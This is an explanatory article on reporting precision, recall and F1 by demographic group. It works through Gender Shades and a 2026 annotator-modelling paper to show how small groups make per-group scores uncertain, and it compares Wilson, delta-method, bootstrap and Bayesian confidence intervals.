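# Reporting classifier performance by demographic group: precision, recall and F1 when some groups are small

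## Per-group evaluation and the models it is applied to

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a model's performance separately for each group of people. The models here are classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category. For example, a classifier might predict whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, or label a comment as hateful or not. Developers usually test a classifier on cases whose right answer they know and publish one score for the whole test set. A disaggregated evaluation sorts the same predictions by the age, gender, education or other attribute of the person behind each case and computes the score for each group.

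Per-group evaluation is needed because a group that makes up little of the test data has little effect on the overall score. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in which 90 test cases come from group A and 10 from group B, and the system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is 90%, so anyone who sees only that figure will think the system works and miss its failure on group B.

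The study that made the practice famous is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The two existing photo collections that the study examined were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in three African and three European countries, with a dermatologist giving the final word on each person's skin type. Overall accuracy ran from 87.9% to 93.7%, which sounds respectable. The error rates by group look like this:

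| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Splitting by one attribute at a time would have missed much of this disparity. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women, an intersectional subgroup (one that combines two or more attributes). To check whether lower-quality photographs in the African portraits explained the disparity, Buolamwini and Gebru examined the South African portraits alone, where image quality was high and consistent and both skin types were present. They found much the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits involved darker-skinned women.

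These figures are from 2017 and do not describe current products. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the three companies had acted on the gaps, and one later stopped developing face-analysis systems.

Barocas and colleagues also named the practice and listed the choices it involves: the goal, who runs the evaluation and when, which groups to compare, where the test data come from, which metrics to use, how to analyze them and how much to publish. Their distinction between confirmatory and exploratory evaluations is especially useful for reading published tables. A confirmatory evaluation sets out a hypothesis in advance and accounts for other factors that could produce a gap, while an exploratory one looks for gaps worth following up. They think most of the well-known examples are exploratory, and they observe that few came from the developers themselves. That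 still seems to hold for general-purpose models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They found that the outsiders covered performance disparities more broadly and more rigorously.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy counts every error the same. But a classifier can be wrong in two ways, and they rarely cost the same. Take a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge, so that the hospital can offer extra care to those it flags. "Positive" here means that the patient came back. Suppose the test set has 100 patients, 20 of whom did:

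| | Came back | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 true positives (TP) | 6 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 8 false negatives (FN) | 74 true negatives (TN) |

This is a confusion matrix, and the scores all follow from its four counts.

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, TP/(TP+FP). The model flagged 18 patients, 12 of them correctly, so precision is 12/18 = 0.67. False positives, here the patients who got extra care without needing it, lower precision. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds, TP/(TP+FN). The model flagged 12 of the 20 patients who came back, so recall is 12/20 = 0.60. False negatives, here the patients who came back and had no extra help, lower recall.

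Either score is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A model that flags all 100 patients has perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. F1 therefore combines the two through their harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/precision and 1/recall. With the counts put in, 1/precision is (TP+FP)/TP and 1/recall is (TP+FN)/TP, so

F1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) = 24/38 = 0.63.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is closer to the smaller of the two. The flag-everyone model gets an F1 of 0.33, while an ordinary average would be 0.60.

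An F1 of 0.63 is not the probability of anything, as Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out in *F\**. They suggest a related measure that is easier to interpret, TP/(TP+FP+FN), which always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1. In the example it is 12/26 = 0.46, which means the model correctly flagged 46% of the patients who either came back or were flagged.

These formulas don't use true negatives. If the hospital adds 900 patients who did not come back, and the model correctly leaves all of them unflagged, accuracy rises from 86% to 98.6% while F1 stays at 0.63. The practice of ignoring true negatives comes from document search, where, as *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) explains, irrelevant documents are so numerous that nobody cares about them. Hand and colleagues think it also suits fraud detection, where there are a huge number of legitimate transactions, but are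 more doubtful about medical diagnosis, where correctly identifying healthy people can matter too. Accuracy has the opposite weakness. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a subgroup of men with a high body mass index for whom a model's accuracy was 0.89 and its recall 0.10. The model missed nine in ten positive cases, but its accuracy was still high because negatives were so common.

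In some fields, recall is called sensitivity or the true positive rate (TPR), and precision is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It is worth checking which measure a paper means, because *Gender Shades* appears to swap the two. It lists a PPV of 89.3% and a TPR of 96.5% for women for Microsoft's program. Recomputing from the numbers of women and men in the photo set gives 89.3% as the share of women whom the program classed as women, which is normally recall, and 96.5% as the share of its "female" answers that were right, which is normally precision. This does not affect the study's error rates, which are the share of each group that the program got wrong.

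#### Which F1?

The 0.63 above is F1 for one class, the patients who came back. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, calls this "binary" averaging in its page on *precision_recall_fscore_support*. Treating "did not come back" as the positive class instead gives an F1 of 0.91. Macro averaging takes the plain mean of the two, 0.77. Micro averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of both classes and computes F1 from the totals, which gives 0.86. When every class is included, micro-averaged F1 always equals accuracy, as scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* notes. Weighted averaging weights each class's F1 by its number of true cases and also happens to give 0.86 here.

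So one set of predictions has an F1 of 0.63, 0.77 or 0.86, depending on a software setting. The literature also has a second version of macro F1, which averages precision and recall across classes before combining them. The two versions differ by less than 0.001 in this example, but they are not equivalent. The averaging runs over the classes that the model predicts, not over demographic groups, and a per-group table repeats the whole calculation within each group.

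Here is that repetition for the 100 patients, if 90 of them belong to group A and 10 to group B:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 | 8 | 6 | 74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Group A | 11 | 5 | 5 | 69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Group B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A group this small can also leave F1 undefined. If nobody in it came back and the model flagged nobody, F1 is zero divided by zero. By default, scikit-learn returns 0, the worst possible score, even though every prediction was correct.

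### What the attribute does in the model

Gender is an "attribute", and non-binary is one of its values, or "groups". "Protected attribute" is a narrower, legal term, and the attributes it covers depend on the country and the context, such as housing or hiring, as *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) explains.

An attribute can have three roles in an evaluation, and it may have more than one of them. It can be what the model predicts, as gender is in *Gender Shades*, or a label for sorting the results, as skin type is in the same study. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), age is only used for sorting. The model takes X-ray images as input, and the researchers split its results by the patient's age afterwards. F1 was lowest for patients under 40 in all three datasets (0.44, 0.62 and 0.34). An attribute can also be an input to the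 model, along with other data about the case.

A group-aware model receives the demographic attribute as an input, and a group-blind model does not. This section covers group-aware models whose makers also split the results by that attribute. For these models, a group's score is also relevant to whether using the attribute helped that group.

A blind model, which never receives the group attribute, can still pick up group membership from other inputs, such as where a person lives, that correlate with it. This is the standard explanation, given in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proposes a test, under which a blind model encodes group membership if someone can work out the group from the model's internal representation of a case more often than chance. Group membership also sometimes carries useful information,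 which a blind model loses, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out.

Group-aware classifiers come in two main kinds. The first predicts a fact about the person. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) describes a model that uses the patient's sex and age group to help screen for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Another example is a model that uses age, gender and education to predict whether someone earns above a certain amount. The study compares such models with generic versions trained without the group attributes. Its minimal standard is that every group should expect more accurate predictions from the version that uses the group attributes. Violations were common across a range of clinical prediction tasks.

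The second kind of model predicts a person's judgment. People disagree about whether a given comment is hateful, and some researchers would rather model that disagreement than settle it by majority vote. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) train a classifier to predict the label that a particular annotator (a person who labeled the texts) gave a text. Its input is the text and the annotator's education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. These demographics describe the annotator, not the comment's writer or target, and the same comment can be a true positive for one annotator and a true negative for another. Their table of F1 scores by group uses binary F1, with "hateful" or "toxic" as the positive class.

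Giving a classifier demographic information may not improve it. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) compared text-only and group-aware hate speech classifiers under four combinations of data split and model design. They found a clear gain from group awareness in one combination, a weak and inconclusive gain in another, and essentially no change in the other two.

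### Why a group's score is only an estimate

Group B's F1 of 0.33 is far below group A's 0.69, but it is calculated from ten patients, only four of whom came back. If the model had identified one more of those four, group B's F1 would have been 0.57. Identifying one more returning patient in group A would have raised its F1 from 0.69 to 0.73.

This is sampling error, the variation in an estimate that comes from testing on one finite sample rather than another. It occurs even when no one has made a mistake. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's performance on a group as a fixed but unknown quantity, defined over the whole population that the group's members come from. The score in a table estimates that quantity from the members who ended up in the test set, and it tends to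 be further off when there are fewer of them.

Groups quickly become small when a test set is split by several attributes at once. Herlihy and colleagues use a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. When they split the patients by gender, age and ethnicity together, nearly half of the 32 subgroups have fewer than 25 people.

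A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed so that over repeated samples it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. If many hospitals each drew their own test set and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, but any single one might not. For group A's recall, 11 out of 16, one standard method gives an interval from about 0.44 to 0.86. For group B's, 1 out of 4, it gives about 0.05 to 0.70. The model may well be worse at finding group B's positives, but it could also be equally good for both groups, and these hundred patients are too few to tell.

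*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) tested software that detects blood clots in the lungs, and reported a confidence interval with each subgroup's result. Performance was broadly consistent across age and sex, but the intervals for racial and ethnic minority groups were too wide to show definitively whether the software worked differently for them.

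## A published table with 64 non-binary and 250 doctoral test labels

Zhang and Çöltekin published F1 scores for about 75 demographic groups, some with thousands of test cases and others with only a few dozen. Their classifiers predict how a particular annotator will label a text. The paper came out in April 2026, and again in July in the proceedings of ACL, a large conference on language technology.

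Each test case here is one annotator's label on one text, so the test size of 64 for non-binary annotators means 64 labels from an unknown number of people.

### The two datasets

The hate speech labels come from a corpus that Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) presented in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. It has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The 11,143 annotators were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each annotator got 26 comments and answered ten questions about each, including whether it was hate speech (yes, no or unclear). According to Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, 56% of the annotators are women, 43% are men and under 1% are non-binary. The public version is smaller because the team removed annotators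 who, for example, answered too fast or too randomly. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 39,565 comments and 7,912 annotators for this version.

The toxicity data come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), in which 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers rated blocks of 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, with the same five rating every comment in a block. The researchers oversampled comments that people tend to disagree about, and 85% of the comments drew some disagreement. About 1% of the participants were non-binary.

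Both datasets have graded ratings, so a yes/no classifier needs a cutoff. Kumar and colleagues count "moderately toxic" and above as toxic. Zhang and Çöltekin's *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), a companion paper on the same datasets, includes a yes/no baseline that counts only ratings above the middle of the scale as positive, so "moderately toxic" is negative. The cutoff changes how many positives each group has, which affects F1.

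### The models and their overall scores

Zhang and Çöltekin compared five models. Each one turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs a probability, with 0.5 as the threshold for a yes. They differ in what they use besides the text:

- Simple Model uses only the text, so it predicts the same label for everyone who read it.
- Multi-Task also gets no demographics. Multi-task methods, as Zhang and Çöltekin describe them in the companion paper, treat predicting each annotator as a separate task.
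- Socio Multi-Hot codes the annotator's demographics as a row of zeros and ones and attaches it to the text vector.
- Socio Embedding also attaches the demographics to the text, but as vectors that the model learns for each attribute value.
- Socio Contrastive, the method that the paper proposes, learns its demographic vectors from annotators who labeled the same text. If two of them gave the same label, training moves their vectors closer together. If they disagreed, it moves the vectors apart.

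Both datasets include demographics such as gender and education. The hate speech data also include income, and the toxicity data include the importance of religion and whether the annotator is a parent.

Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text. All the labels on a comment went into either the training set or the test set, but one annotator's labels could be in both. Cai and Zafarani, who used the same hate speech corpus, held out annotators as well, so their models had to predict the labels of people who were absent from training.

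The scores are averages over six training runs. Socio Contrastive scored best on both tasks, with an F1 of 0.725 for hate speech (standard deviation across runs 0.018) and 0.645 for toxicity (0.008).

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the demographics. Simple Model scores only 0.427 for women and 0.398 for men on hate speech, which makes the improvement look large. But when Zhang and Çöltekin encoded the texts with the language model BERT, Simple Model reached 0.698 overall and Socio Contrastive 0.708, a difference well within the spread across runs.

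### The scores by group

These are some of the rows for Socio Contrastive:

| Task | Annotator group | Test labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Female | 6,018 | 0.735 |
| Hate speech | Male | 4,225 | 0.711 |
| Hate speech | Non-binary | 64 | 0.711 |
| Hate speech | Master's degree | 999 | 0.719 |
| Hate speech | PhD | 149 | 0.652 |
| Toxicity | Female | 8,515 | 0.640 |
| Toxicity | Male | 7,428 | 0.651 |
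| Toxicity | Non-binary | 86 | 0.685 |
| Toxicity | Master's degree | 2,436 | 0.738 |
| Toxicity | Doctoral degree | 250 | 0.525 |
| Toxicity | Transgender | 252 | 0.904 |
| Toxicity | Not transgender | 15,709 | 0.637 |

On hate speech, the model scores the same for non-binary annotators as for men, and on toxicity it scores higher for them than for men or women. It scores lower for people with doctorates than for people with master's degrees on both tasks, by 0.21 on toxicity. Someone skimming this table would probably conclude that the model works as well for non-binary annotators as for anyone else, fails people with doctorates, and does extremely well for transgender annotators.

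The other models' scores cast doubt on the conclusion about non-binary annotators. On the same 64 hate speech labels, Socio Multi-Hot scores 0.596, its lowest for any gender, while Socio Embedding scores 0.744, its highest. On the 6,018 labels from women, the two models score 0.698 and 0.706. The smallest group in either table is people who gave their education as "other". On their 38 toxicity labels, the same two models score 0.302 and 0.665.

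The results for doctorate holders and transgender annotators are more consistent. On toxicity, all five models score lower for people with doctorates than for people with master's degrees, and all five score highest for transgender annotators. But the models were all tested on the same labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. If the 252 labels from transgender annotators happen to be easy to predict, every model will score higher on them.

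Large gaps also occur between large groups. On toxicity, F1 is 0.702 for annotators who consider religion very important (4,803 labels) and 0.554 for those who consider it unimportant (5,848 labels).

### What the tables leave out

Each row has an F1 score for each model and a test size. The tables do not include:

- confidence intervals, so readers have to guess from the test size how far off a score might be
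- precision and recall for each group, though the paper has both for the test set as a whole
- base rates, meaning the share of each group's labels that are "hateful" or "toxic"
- the number of annotators behind each group's labels
- the spread of each group's score across the six training runs.

Without precision, recall and base rates, the same F1 can describe very different behavior. For example, the published row for non-binary annotators on hate speech, with an F1 of 0.711, fits both of the following hypothetical cases. If these annotators called 16 of their 64 texts hateful, and the model flagged all 16 plus 13 others, recall would be 1.00, precision 0.55 and F1 0.711. If they called 29 texts hateful, and the model flagged 16 of those and nothing else, recall would be 0.55 and precision 1.00, but F1 would still be 0.711. In the first case the model predicts too often that non-binary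 annotators will find a text hateful, and in the second it misses nearly half of the texts they find hateful.

The number of annotators matters because labels from one person tend to resemble each other. Zhang and Çöltekin note that annotators labeled an average of only about 20 items each. The 64 labels could therefore come from 64 people with one label each, or from three or four people whose comments were nearly all in the test set. In the second case, the score would mostly reflect how predictable those few people are.

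It would also help to know how many different texts each group's labels cover. In the hate speech corpus, 6 of each annotator's 26 comments came from a shared reference set of 70. Each reference comment was therefore labeled by roughly 950 annotators on average, while an ordinary comment got only a handful. If a few reference comments are in the test set, they could supply a large part of its labels.

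The missing spread across runs matters even to readers who only care about the overall pattern. When Socio Contrastive used RoBERTa, another language model, as its text encoder, the standard deviation across runs on hate speech was 0.029 for F1 but 0.112 for recall. A fairly steady F1 can therefore hide large swings in how many hateful labels the model finds, even on the whole test set of over 10,000 labels.

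### The authors' own warning

Zhang and Çöltekin observe that at first glance there is no significant difference between majority and minority groups, but they caution against overinterpreting this. They think their method has the potential to make models fairer to minority opinions, but they do not credit it with the good scores for small groups.

They give two reasons for caution. The first is the test size. With 64 and 86 non-binary labels, the texts may happen to be easy (clearly hateful or clearly harmless) or hard, so the findings "may be statistically unreliable". For toxicity, the way Kumar and colleagues assigned comments adds to this worry. Each participant rated one block of 20 comments, and different blocks contained different comments, so an easy block can raise a small group's score without much affecting a large group's.

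The second reason is that members of a group may be especially sensitive to texts that attack that group, but random assignment may give them too few such texts for this to show up in the score. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators of the same hate speech corpus were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group, after controlling for how hateful each comment was overall. A model could then do well on the ordinary comments that most non-binary annotators happened to get and badly on comments about non-binary people, where these annotators' views may differ most from other people's.

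Zhang and Çöltekin propose that all annotators label a shared set of items that includes potentially disputed cases. Differences in the texts could then no longer explain differences between groups. The reference set in the hate speech corpus partly does this, since every annotator labeled six comments from the same 70. But its creators picked those comments as the best examples of each level of hatefulness, which is nearly the opposite of picking disputed cases. A shared set also wouldn't by itself add non-binary annotators, so their scores would still depend on few people.

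### Questions the tables raise

- How much worse, or better, could the model really be for non-binary annotators than 64 or 86 labels suggest?
- Would the same groups still be at the top and bottom after another training run, or with different texts in the test set? The tables come from a single split, whereas Zhang and Çöltekin repeated each experiment in the companion paper on five random splits.
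- Is the model bad at predicting doctorate holders, or do they call fewer comments toxic, or did they get harder comments?
- Why is F1 so high for transgender annotators, even for a model that only uses the text? *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that transgender annotators showed the highest degree of polarization in the same toxicity data, which would not lead one to expect them to be easy to predict.
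- With about 75 groups in the two tables, how large a gap between the best and the worst should one expect from chance alone?
- Did giving the model people's gender and education improve its predictions for the groups in question?
- Should a group with 38 labels have its own row, or is it better to merge it with another group or leave it out?

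## Sampling error in a group's precision, recall and F1

Zhang and Çöltekin's classifier has an F1 of 0.711 for non-binary annotators on 64 hate speech labels, and 0.525 for annotators with doctorates on 250 toxicity labels. The sampling error in these scores depends on how many of the labels each metric uses and how many people gave them, and both numbers are smaller than the test size in the table.

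### Each metric has its own denominator

The paper has no confusion matrix for any group, so here is an invented one for the non-binary annotators, chosen to have 64 labels and about the right F1:

| | Annotator said hateful | Annotator said not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted hateful | 20 (TP) | 9 (FP) |
| Model predicted not hateful | 7 (FN) | 28 (TN) |

F1 is 40/56 = 0.714. (The published 0.711 is an average over six training runs, so no single matrix has to match it exactly.)

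Recall is 20/27 = 0.74. It uses only the 27 examples that the annotators labeled hateful, so its sample size is 27. Precision is 20/29 = 0.69 and uses only the 29 examples that the model predicted to be hateful. F1 uses the 36 examples in at least one of these two sets, which leaves out the 28 true negatives.

The denominators of precision and recall can be far smaller than the group. If non-binary annotators had called 10% of their 64 texts hateful, recall would be based on six labels. Precision's denominator is the number of texts the model flags, so unlike recall's, it can differ between models tested on the same group. If one model flags 30 texts and another flags five, the second model's precision is much less certain.

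With counts this small, a single prediction visibly moves the score:

| Change to the matrix | New F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds one more hateful label (FN becomes TP) | 0.737 | +0.023 |
| The model misses one more (TP becomes FN) | 0.691 | −0.023 |
| One false alarm fewer (FP becomes TN) | 0.727 | +0.013 |
| One false alarm more (TN becomes FP) | 0.702 | −0.013 |

F1 would be 0.78 if the model had found three more of the hateful labels, and 0.64 if it had missed three more. For the 6,018 labels from women, finding one more hateful label would change F1 by roughly 0.0002.

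#### When the denominator is zero

Recall is undefined for a group without positives, and precision is undefined if the model flagged nobody in the group. F1 is undefined only if both are true, as in the introduction's example. If a group has four positives and the model flags nobody, precision is 0/0, but recall and F1 are both 0, as they should be, because the model missed all four positives.

Small groups often have no positive cases. If 5% of a population's cases are positive, a random sample of 20 cases has no positives 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). The sensible entry for recall is then a blank instead of a 0, with the number of positives next to it.

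### Intervals for precision and recall

Precision and recall are both proportions: some number of successes out of n, where n is the metric's own denominator. If the n cases are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) models recall in this way, with the group's positives as the tosses. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is then

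SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the observed proportion. For the recall of 20/27, this is √(0.741 × 0.259/27) = 0.084. The simple 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, since a normal distribution has 95% of its mass within that distance of its center. This gives 0.58 to 0.91. Because n is under the square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many positives.

The simple interval can include impossible values, and it has zero width when the estimate is 0 or 1. In the hospital example, the model found one of the four group B patients who came back, and the simple interval for that recall runs from −0.17 to 0.67, although recall can't be negative. If the model had found all four, p(1−p) would be zero and the interval would run from 1.00 to 1.00, implying no uncertainty despite the small sample. Even with 27 positives, the interval extends past 1 when recall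 is between about 0.88 and 1.

The interval is also too narrow on average, which is harder to notice. Simulating many test sets from a known true value shows how often the interval contains that value, which is called its coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, did this for accuracy, which is also a proportion. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 cases, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer cases.

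#### The Wilson interval

The simple interval goes wrong because it computes the standard error from the observed proportion, which is itself unreliable. The Wilson interval instead considers every possible true value q and keeps those for which the observed p would be within 1.96 of *q's* standard errors:

(p − q)² ≤ z² q(1−q)/n, with z = 1.96

A true recall of 0.7, for example, would often produce four hits out of four, so 0.7 belongs in the interval for a perfect score. Solving this quadratic for q gives the two ends:

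(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval's center is slightly closer to 0.5 than p is. The interval never goes below 0 or above 1, and it never shrinks to a point. For four hits out of four it runs from 0.51 to 1.00. The intervals for groups A and B in the introduction were Wilson intervals. For the invented non-binary matrix, the two methods compare like this:

| Metric | Estimate | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
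|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20/27 = 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.91 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Precision | 20/29 = 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 48/64 = 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

Accuracy has the narrowest interval because it is the only one of the three that uses all 64 labels.

In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson interval had close to the right coverage at every size. They prefer it to the Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that Wilson's method is biased for one-sided bounds. A lower bound on recall, for example, is right too rarely when the true recall is low and too often when it is high. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, avoids this bias.

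### An interval for F1

F1 is not a proportion of anything, so the binomial formula doesn't apply to it directly. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, get around this by going through a related score that is a proportion. The steps are:

1. Set aside the true negatives. This leaves m = TP + FP + FN labels, here 36.
2. Compute J = TP/m, the share of these labels that are true positives. Here J = 20/36 = 0.556. This is Hand and colleagues' alternative to F1.
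3. Write F1 in terms of J. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals m + TP. Dividing the top and bottom of 2TP/(m + TP) by m gives F1 = 2J/(1+J).
4. Since J is a proportion, its standard error is √(J(1−J)/m) = √(0.556 × 0.444/36) = 0.083.
5. Convert this into a standard error for F1. The slope of 2J/(1+J) is 2/(1+J)², which is 0.83 here, so a small error in J produces an error 0.83 times as large in F1. (Statisticians call this step the delta method.)

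The result is

SE(F1) ≈ 2/(1+J)² × √(J(1−J)/m) = 0.83 × 0.083 = 0.068

and the 95% interval is 0.714 ± 1.96 × 0.068, or roughly 0.58 to 0.85. Bowyer and colleagues arrive at the same formula in a form that needs no J: √(F1(1−F1)(2−F1)/(2TP+FP+FN)).

An F1 of 0.58 would be well below the model's overall score of 0.725, and 0.85 would be well above its score for any group in the hate speech table. The published number is therefore weak evidence about whether the model works better or worse for non-binary annotators.

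For women, the interval is about ten times narrower. In the hate speech test set, 43% of all labels were "hateful". If that share was the same for women's labels, and the model's precision and recall for women were equal, then m is about 3,250 and the interval is 0.735 ± 0.014.

Putting F1 and the test size straight into the binomial formula gives too narrow an interval, because the test size includes true negatives, which F1 doesn't use. For the non-binary row, the formula gives ±0.11 instead of ±0.13.

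Lam and colleagues tested the delta-method interval in small samples by simulating a million test sets for each of 18 conditions. When half the cases were positive and precision and recall were both 0.8, the interval contained the true F1 90.5% of the time with 25 cases, 92.5% with 50 and 94.1% with 100. With 25 cases, 23% of the intervals extended past 0 or 1. They recommend computing a Wilson interval for J and converting its endpoints with 2J/(1+J), which kept coverage close to 95% at every sample size. For the non-binary matrix, this method gives an interval of 0.57 to 0.83.

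### The bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. For the non-binary row, one draws 64 labels at random with replacement from the original 64, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. One then computes F1 on this resample, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. The idea is that the resamples differ from the test set in about the way the test set differs from the population.

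A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible set of true proportions was before anyone saw the data. The usual choice is a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every split of cases into TP, FP, FN and TN as equally likely. Updating it with the data amounts to adding one case to each cell of the observed matrix. One then draws thousands of sets of true proportions from the updated distribution, computes F1 for each, and again takes the middle 95%. This credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the prior and the data. People often interpret a confidence interval the same way, which is incorrect.

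Here are all four methods for the non-binary matrix and for the ten patients of group B, whose matrix was TP 1, FP 1, FN 3 and TN 5:

| Method | Non-binary annotators (F1 = 0.71) | Group B (F1 = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (delta method) | 0.58 to 0.85 | −0.15 to 0.82 |
| Wilson interval for J, converted | 0.57 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| Bootstrap | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0 to about 0.80 |
| Flat Dirichlet prior | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.07 to 0.73 |

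The choice of method hardly matters with 64 labels, but it starts to matter with ten patients. The bootstrap interval for group B begins at exactly 0 because 35% of the resamples leave out the one true positive. But the true F1 can't be 0, since the model found one returning patient.

The bootstrap does worst when a cell of the confusion matrix is empty, because resampling can't fill it. If a model makes no errors on a small group, every resample is also free of errors, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Some resamples may also have no positives, which leaves recall undefined. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. It compares the share of a subgroup whom the model predicted to be high earners with the share among everyone else. One subgroup had only two people in the test set,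 both girls under 18. The bootstrap interval for the difference was −0.204 to −0.192, only about one percentage point wide. The simple normal interval was the same, but the Bayesian interval, with a flat prior, ran from −0.19 to 0.49.

The weakness of the Bayesian interval is that it depends most on the prior when a group has little data. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with one based on the training data, the upper end of the interval for the two girls fell from 0.49 to 0.01. The same change moved the upper end for a group of 1,522 people by less than 0.02. A Dirichlet prior that is flat over the four cells is also not flat over F1, because three of the four cells don't contain true positives. It puts the median F1 at about 0.45 before any data, so it pulls down the estimate for a small group on which the model does well. The interval can also exclude the observed score.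 For example, if a model finds four out of four positives, its observed recall is 1, but the Bayesian interval from a flat prior on recall is 0.48 to 0.995.

Other priors are also reasonable. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) puts separate flat priors on the base rate, the recall and the true negative rate (the share of actual negatives that the model doesn't flag). This makes it easy to work out what precision would be in a population with a different base rate, which is awkward with the Dirichlet prior.

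Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals for F1 had almost exactly the right coverage, while bootstrap intervals covered the true value too rarely in small samples. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method because the main simulation drew the true values from the prior that the method assumes. But they also tried other distributions of true values, and across their experiments the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than normal-approximation intervals and often did better.

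Their advice conflicts with an earlier guide, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends normal intervals for language model tests and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. They disagree mostly because Miller has tests with many questions in mind, whereas demographic tables contain both large and small groups. Any method will do for the 6,018 labels from women, but the Wilson or Bayesian interval is safer for a group with a few dozen labels or fewer. Ferrara and colleagues switch to the Bayesian method when any of the four counts in their comparison is below 30, and every count in the non-binary matrix is below that.

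### Several labels from one person

These intervals assume that the labels are independent, but they aren't, because most annotators gave several. The toxicity test set has 16,151 labels from 2,656 annotators, about six each. The hate speech test set has 10,359 labels from 2,263 annotators, about 4.6 each. If annotators in the small groups gave typical numbers of labels, the 250 doctoral labels come from about 40 people and the 64 non-binary labels from about 14.

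The model's errors on one person's labels tend to be alike. Suppose that one of the annotators with a doctorate finds almost nothing toxic. The model's inputs include the annotator's age, education, politics and so on, but not the annotator's threshold for toxicity, so it gives the same prediction for everyone who shares those traits. It will therefore keep wrongly predicting "toxic" for this annotator. Six labels from this person mostly repeat one piece of information, that the group includes someone with a high threshold.

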